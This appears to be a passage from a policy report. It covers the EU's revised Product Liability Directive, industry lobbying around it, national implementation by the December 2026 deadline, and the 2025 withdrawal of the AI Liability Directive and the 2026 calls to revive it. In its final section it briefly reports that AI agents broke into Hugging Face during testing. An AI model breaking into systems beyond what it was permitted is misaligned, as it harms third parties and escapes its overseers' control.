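Matching wording is also weak evidence of influence. The Council's negotiating position already excluded information when CCIA Europe (2023) asked negotiators in November 2023 to keep that exclusion. Hacker and PEOPIL had also wanted the open-source exclusion in the articles. According to the October statement, the proposal to cover software in proportion to its role in another product came from Parliament's mandate. Eight associations supported it, but negotiators dropped it.

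On work data, ITI got more than it had asked for. In 2022 it wanted to exclude data used "primarily" for work, but the revised PLD excludes any data used even partly for work. A freelancer who loses a contact list that includes both friends and clients therefore has no claim. Recital 22 gives the risk of too many lawsuits as the reason, which was also ITI's concern. The rule for physical property is more generous to claimants, since it excludes only items used exclusively for work.

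Whether a manufacturer is liable when an owner ignores an update depends on when the defect arose. Suppose hackers find a new way to take over a robot mower, the manufacturer sends a fix, and the owner doesn't install it. If the mower was safe by the standards in force when it went on sale, recital 51 points towards no liability for the manufacturer, even if the victim is a neighbour who had no say in whether the fix was installed. If the flaw was there from the start, the manufacturer cannot use the defence that the defect arose later. The owner's failure to install the fix does not reduce the neighbour's compensation either, because Article 13(1) disregards the acts and omissions of third parties.

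Under Article 4(5), a product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer is able to supply updates, even if it has stopped supporting the product. The directive does not require manufacturers to supply updates, but a company that leaves a dangerous vulnerability unfixed cannot avoid liability by arguing that the vulnerability appeared after the sale. Recital 30 does let courts consider a product's expected lifespan when they decide how much safety people could expect.

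In other places the negotiators made the law stricter than the Commission had proposed:

- The limit for injuries that are slow to appear rose from 15 years to 25.
- Compensation now extends to non-material losses such as pain and suffering, where national law allows it. The August 2022 letter had opposed this.
- Article 9(6) lets a court order a company to present its evidence in an easily understandable form, and under recital 42 the company may have to compile new documents.
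- Article 18 lets countries keep existing exceptions to the development-risk defence, which the Commission had wanted to end, and create new ones for specific types of product.

ITI had asked about products that keep learning. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. Small software companies received some protection. Under Article 12(2), they can agree with the manufacturer of the finished product that it will not reclaim compensation from them. The agreement does not affect the injured person's claim.

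### The 2026 campaign for a pause

After the directive became law, business groups turned to its implementation. In March 2025 the U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform (2025), an affiliate of the US Chamber of Commerce, sent EU governments notes on writing the directive into national law. Early in 2026 the Chamber led a group of five US trade associations that wrote to Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. The Financial Times' *US businesses urge Trump to intervene over new EU consumer rules* (May 2026) reports that the group asked Greer to raise its concerns with the Commission and to consider requesting a "pause" in implementation. The article names two of the five, the Chamber and the US Council for International Business, and does not mention ITI.

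The letter arrived during trade talks in which President Trump was threatening to raise tariffs on European cars. Greer's office declined to comment, and the Commission replied that the directive balanced innovation and legal certainty against the protection of victims. A pause would have required new EU legislation, because the directive fixes the deadline. The EU had not moved the deadline by early December.

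The associations complained mainly about the burden of proof. Kristen Kaufman of the US Council for International Business gave the Financial Times the example of a patient harmed by an AI diagnostic tool. Under the old rules, Kaufman said, the patient had to prove that a defect caused the injury, whereas "now the manufacturer has to show the product wasn't defective". The newspaper went further in its own summary, describing claimants as presumed to have been injured.

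Neither account matches Article 10. Its first paragraph requires the claimant to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, as the 1985 law did. A court can presume the defect or the link under certain conditions, but no provision lets it presume the damage.

Suppose the tool misses a tumour on a scan, and the patient starts treatment a year late. The patient must first prove that the delay did harm. The missed tumour would not by itself prove a defect, since good tools also miss some tumours. The court would have to presume a defect if the manufacturer disobeyed a disclosure order, if the tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. A single missed tumour probably would not count as an obvious malfunction.

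The patient's remaining option is Article 10(4), the presumption for complex cases. The patient could ask the court to order disclosure of the tool's test results. If the results showed that the tool missed this type of tumour far more often than comparable tools, the court could find a defect likely and, if full proof remained excessively difficult, presume one. The manufacturer would then have to prove that the tool was not defective. If the results looked normal and the patient had no other evidence, the presumption would not apply and the claim would fail.

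So Kaufman's description is accurate only for cases that have already passed these tests. In one respect, the tests are easier to pass than those in the Commission's proposal, because the claimant no longer has to show separately that the product contributed to the damage. Under Recital 48, claimants also need only argue that proof is too difficult, not prove that it is. But the final text is stricter in that it applies the presumption only if the difficulties remain after disclosure.

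The presumption could be very hard to rebut once it applies. A manufacturer that cannot explain why its model missed the tumour will also struggle to show that the model was sound. Much therefore depends on how courts interpret "likely", which the directive does not define. In Ireland, where judges decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, the new test may not differ much from the ordinary one. It could matter far more in Germany, where judges must normally be convinced that a fact is true.

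### National laws and the deadline of 9 December 2026

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and many countries were slow to write them. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that about a third of the 27 member states had published draft bills. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) gave a full count less than four months before the deadline:

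| Stage | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps, no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Januschewsky found Austria far behind. The Austrian justice ministry's draft reached parliament on 23 October and the consultation on it closed on 12 November, but parliament still had no government bill on 4 December, five days before the deadline.

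Delay mostly hurts claimants, because an injured person generally cannot rely on a directive directly against a private company. An Austrian court would have to apply the existing 1988 product liability act and interpret it in line with the directive as far as the act's wording allows. Whether standalone software is a product under that act was disputed.

Countries are also supposed to adopt the same rules, since Article 3 forbids stricter or weaker ones unless the directive provides otherwise. Reed Smith nevertheless found differences in the drafts. Finland and Sweden used less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties" for the presumption in complex cases. This could make the presumption easier for claimants to use, and courts may have to decide whether the directive permits that wording. Finland will also continue to exclude the development-risk defence, as Article 18 allows, while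 Germany keeps the defence except for genetically engineered products.

Even where the national law is ready, it will reach most products slowly, because the new rules cover only products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. The directive originally gave the date as 9 December, which would have left products first sold on that day outside both the old law and the new one, but a correction later changed it. A robot mower that went on the market in November 2026 stays under the 1985 rules, even if it injures somebody in 2030. A software update could change that if it substantially modifies the mower, because recital 40 treats the modified product as newly put on the market.

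## The campaign against the AI Liability Directive and its withdrawal, 2023 to 2026

While the product liability proposal moved towards adoption, Parliament and the Council suspended work on the AILD until they had adopted the AI Act, because the AILD used the Act's definitions and its duties for high-risk systems. ITI does not appear to have published its own position paper on the AILD. In October 2023 its director general for Europe, Guido Lobrano, said in a statement quoted by Axios that the new product liability rules, the AILD and the AI Act together "may affect the competitiveness of the European innovation ecosystem".

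### The updated text and the governments' comments

The European Commission sent governments an updated text in July 2024, after the adoption of the AI Act. It changed little beyond definitions and cross-references. In the explanatory memorandum to its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the Commission still based its case mainly on the single market. A claim normally falls under the law of the country where the damage occurs, so a company that sells across the EU faces 27 liability regimes. In a 2020 survey, 43% of companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as an external obstacle, more than named any other. The Commission also expected the regimes to diverge further, since the AI strategies of Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal mentioned plans to clarify liability.

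Parliament's legal affairs committee, JURI, had meanwhile asked Parliament's research service for a further assessment. The study, published on 19 September 2024, recommended a much wider law. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), the study proposed covering general-purpose AI and other software, combining fault-based with strict liability, and replacing the directive with a regulation, which applies directly without national laws to implement it.

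Hungary, which then chaired the Council's meetings, asked governments for written comments. Fourteen of the 27 replied, and their answers appear in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (17 October 2024). The table sorts these governments by what they said about the AILD's central provision, the presumption of a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output.

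| Position | Governments |
|---|---|
| Stop negotiating on the directive | France |
| Delete the presumption | Sweden |
| Accept the presumption as proposed | Croatia |
| Accept a presumption in principle, with conditions, changes or open questions | Austria, Denmark, Italy, Lithuania, Netherlands |
| Criticise the conditions without saying whether to keep the presumption | Belgium, Czechia, Finland, Poland |
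| Consider strict liability | Latvia |
| No comment | Portugal |

France thought the directive unnecessary because French judges can already order a party to produce evidence and presume a causal link. It also said that, at a meeting on 17 May 2024, a majority of governments had expressed major reservations about continuing the talks. Sweden mentioned only objections from "several other Member States". The written comments don't show which description is right, because almost half the governments sent none.

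Eight of the fourteen found the text too complicated or asked for simpler rules, and several of these thought it did too little for victims. The Netherlands gave the example of an AI vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby's chair. The software might have failed to recognise the chair, or it might have recognised it but the steering jammed. The claimant would have had to prove that the software caused the collision before the presumption could apply. The Dutch government feared that these conditions would make claims harder to prove than they already were under Dutch law. It wanted the presumption to cover the whole causal link between the defendant's fault and the damage.

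Belgium objected to recital 15, which excluded cases where a person weighs the AI's advice before acting. Quoting Hacker, it warned that companies could escape the directive by having employees rubber-stamp the output. Denmark, by contrast, wanted the directive to cover only high-risk AI. Finland "strongly" opposed letting people obtain evidence before they sue.

This encouraged industry groups. In its *Statement on the AI Liability Directive* (5 November 2024), the technology association DIGITALEUROPE called the directive "simply not needed" after product liability was extended to software, and backed "the many member states who are questioning this proposal".

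### The joint statement of January 2025

Parliament's internal market committee, IMCO, debated the directive on 28 January 2025. Its lead member on the file, the Polish conservative Kosma Złotowski, wanted to reject it. According to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, the German liberal Svenja Hahn said that many stakeholders she had met wanted the Commission to withdraw the directive because they knew of no case that existing law failed to cover.

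ITI and eleven other associations called on the Commission to withdraw the AILD the next day, one day before a JURI hearing on the directive. Their joint statement, MedTech Europe's *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive* (2025), is ITI's clearest recorded call for withdrawal. The August 2022 letter had only asked for narrower rules. The coalition was also broader than the earlier ones, since associations of drug companies and medical device makers joined ITI's usual allies, such as CCIA Europe, DOT Europe and AmCham EU.

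The associations relied most on the revised PLD. They described it as a comprehensive compensation framework that already covered AI, and said the EU should test it in practice before adding new rules. ITI had asked lawmakers in 2022 and 2023 to exclude standalone software from that law, but they included it, so ITI could fairly cite the law as already covering AI.

The revised PLD does not cover every loss, however. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) lists purely financial losses, infringements of personality rights such as privacy, and damage to commercially used property among the gaps. Those affected include the rejected job applicant and a person who has to borrow at a higher rate because a scoring system wrongly rated them a bad risk. Getting evidence is an obstacle in such disputes. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice protected a company's credit-scoring formula as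 a trade secret. Years of experience with the revised PLD would not show whether these people can obtain compensation, because the law does not apply to their losses.

Bertolini, a law professor who wrote a study for JURI, doubts that the revised PLD will work well even within its own field. The 1985 law produced few court cases and even fewer successful claims. The revision helps claimants with evidence but still requires them to establish a defect, which Bertolini expects to be rare and costly for complex AI. This is a prediction, and the associations were entitled to ask for experience with the revised law first. Czechia similarly told the Council that it could not judge the need for new rules without any cases to examine.

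In a footnote, the associations said that the research service's initial appraisal of the Commission's impact assessment confirmed "the absence of evidence of a clear legal gap". The only finding they reported in support was that the impact assessment did not clearly explain how the AILD would interact with laws such as the revised PLD. That is a fair criticism of the Commission's preparation, but it does not show that there was no legal gap. The footnote also omitted the research service's September 2024 study, which had recommended extending the directive.

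The associations next listed the AI Act and five other sets of EU rules that already apply to AI, among them the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Digital Services Act. These rules did overlap with the proposed directive, but most have a different purpose. The AI Act lets regulators fine a company and gives people a right to complain and, in some cases, to receive an explanation, but it does not give them a right to compensation. The GDPR does, but only for breaches of data protection law.

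They also said that many national liability laws already cover AI. This is true, since a judge can apply ordinary fault rules to a new technology, but the governments' comments show how much the outcome may depend on the country. A French judge can order a company to hand over evidence before a lawsuit begins. Austrian law generally does not allow this, and Lithuanian law allows a disclosure order only once the claimant has sued.

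The associations argued that businesses in a supply chain already agree by contract who bears which risk, and that the AILD might disrupt these arrangements. This argument does not address the people the directive was mainly meant for, injured outsiders who have no contract with anyone in the chain. Companies could also have kept agreeing among themselves who would ultimately pay. The argument was stronger where the claimant was itself a business customer. The AILD covered companies as victims, and the Netherlands asked whether it would apply when a claimant sues the same defendant both under a contract and in tort (the law of non-contractual harm), which was not clear from the text.

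On competitiveness, the associations warned of higher costs and less investment but gave no figures. The Commission's estimate of a benefit depended on the directive making national laws more alike. Axel Voss, the German Christian Democrat who led JURI's work on the file, defended the directive on this ground. "We have 27 different liability laws in the Member States", Voss told IMCO, and suggested combining them. He added that he would consider dropping the directive if it proved to add no value for businesses, consumers or governments.

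The AILD would have aligned the 27 national systems only slightly, and a company would still have needed a local lawyer in each country. *Anatomy of a Fall* concludes that the directive would have helped victims more than businesses, and that victims therefore lose more from its withdrawal. This weakens the Commission's economic case, but it also makes the associations' fears about competitiveness look exaggerated, since a directive that changed so little was unlikely to drive investment away.

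### From the work programme to the formal withdrawal

The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme, published on 11 February, that it planned to withdraw the AILD. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* quotes the Commission's reason as "No foreseeable agreement". The Commission added it would consider whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach.

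When the Commission predicted a deadlock, Parliament and the Council had not begun negotiating with each other, and neither had adopted a negotiating position. Voss planned to publish a draft report in June and expected a vote of the full Parliament in February 2026. Poland, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2025, had shown interest in continuing work on the directive.

Voss warned of a "Wild West" for AI liability. According to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, the directive's supporters in Parliament blamed the withdrawal mainly on the technology industry's pressure for simpler regulation. In April, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told JURI members that the EU had proposed many digital rules in recent years and needed to simplify them before presenting new ones. She also argued that the AILD would have led to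 fragmented rules across the EU, as IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports. Withdrawing the directive leaves more room for differences between national rules than adopting it would have, though she was right that its minimum standards would have allowed some.

Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had been one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, wrote to the Commission asking it to include an updated directive in its upcoming digital simplification package, as Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI* reports. IMCO, by contrast, voted by 32 to 15 on 20 May to reject the text, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The vote was only an opinion to JURI, the lead committee,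 but it showed that the directive was in trouble in Parliament as well as in the Council.

Bertolini's study for JURI, published in July, gave neither camp what it wanted. It compared four options:

1. Withdraw the AILD.
2. Keep it largely as it was.
3. Rewrite it with a specific fault-based rule for high-risk AI.
4. Replace its approach with strict liability for high-risk AI.

Bertolini rejected the first option because countries would write their own rules. Germany already had a law on automated driving, and Italy was considering a bill on AI. He thought the second option was even worse. To benefit from the presumption, claimants would have had to prove so much that courts would probably have fallen back on familiar national rules, and a weak EU law might have blocked a better one.

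He preferred the fourth. A single operator, meaning whoever controls the system and profits from it, would pay for the harm without proof of fault, insure the risk and recover part of the cost from other companies in the chain. The victim would not have to find out whose mistake caused the accident. This would also have exposed companies to far more liability than the AILD, so the study does not support the idea that the AILD was too strict, though it does support the complaint of governments and industry that the text was too complicated.

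The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025. Parliament could have asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the withdrawal, and Bertuzzi (2025) noted the parallel with a legal action over a withdrawn bill on patents in *EU parliamentary committee to vote on AI liability withdrawal challenge next week*. JURI voted against suing on 3 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*. The vote does not necessarily mean that most members welcomed the withdrawal. *Anatomy of a Fall* had predicted that the court would probably uphold it unless the Commission failed to give adequate reasons.

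### The calls for revival in October 2026

The subject came back a year later, after a series of incidents with AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a renewed debate about who should pay when a system causes harm during testing, before its developer sells it. Virkkunen maintained at a summit in Dublin that the AI Act was enough to handle the risks from agents.

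Parliament debated AI governance on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Social Democrat, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that covers testing and development. She compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, for which everyone holds the manufacturer liable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook and that the Greens and Social Democrats were living on "a completely different planet".

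The revised PLD already treats defective software much like a defective charger, so van Sparrentak's comparison does not show what the AILD would have added. Kokalari's answer overlooks the difference between punishing a company and compensating its victim. Benifei had drawn that distinction in an interview shortly before the debate (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

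The Hugging Face break-in is a better test. The revised PLD would not help, because it compensates only natural persons and covers only products that a company has put on the market or into service. A company such as Hugging Face could have used the AILD, but the directive offered much less help where a system was not high-risk. France had pointed out in 2024 that the text did not address developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, on whom the AI Act had since imposed new duties. Reviving the 2022 directive unchanged would therefore do little about the incidents that prompted calls for its return.

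Commissioner Jozef Síkela, answering for the Commission, said it had supported the directive, but "there was a big reluctance by the Council to take this forward" and no agreement was in sight. He said the AI Act and the revised PLD cover some aspects of liability, and did not promise a new proposal.

### Why the Commission dropped the directive

The documents support Síkela's explanation best. France opposed further talks in writing more than three months before the work programme. It also recalled that other governments had doubts in May 2024, eight months before ITI signed the call for withdrawal. Still, France was the only one of the fourteen governments to ask in its written comments for the talks to end. Most of the others wanted a different text, and some wanted a stronger one. The Commission could have rewritten the proposal, as Voss and Benifei asked.

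A proposal that governments dislike can remain in the Council for years without action. The simplification agenda helps to explain why the Commission withdrew this one instead. In early 2025 the Commission was looking for rules to cut, after Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had urged the EU to make its economy more competitive. The directive was stalled and had no settled majority behind it, so it was easy to give up. Virkkunen's remarks in April support this reading, since she spoke of simplification as well as disagreement.

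The case for American pressure rests mostly on timing. US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris in the same week as the work programme, and van Sparrentak later accused the Commission of scrapping rules to please President Trump. *Anatomy of a Fall* acknowledges that US opposition may have influenced the decision, but says the directive's prospects were already poor. A year's programme takes more than a few days to prepare, so the speech itself can hardly have been decisive. Earlier private pressure is possible, but no published document shows it.

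Industry did lobby, and the Commission did what the twelve associations had asked within two weeks of their request. The short interval is weak evidence of influence, for the same reason that the timing of Vance's speech is. Hahn's remark about the stakeholders she had met is stronger evidence, because it shows that industry's arguments reached members of Parliament and that at least one member repeated them in debate. Lobbying may also have had a slower effect, by helping to make simplification a priority.

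ITI's own role is harder to trace, because no known record shows it discussing the withdrawal with the Commission. Its video call with Breton's cabinet took place before the AILD was published, and the register entry that lists the call is a year older than the work programme.
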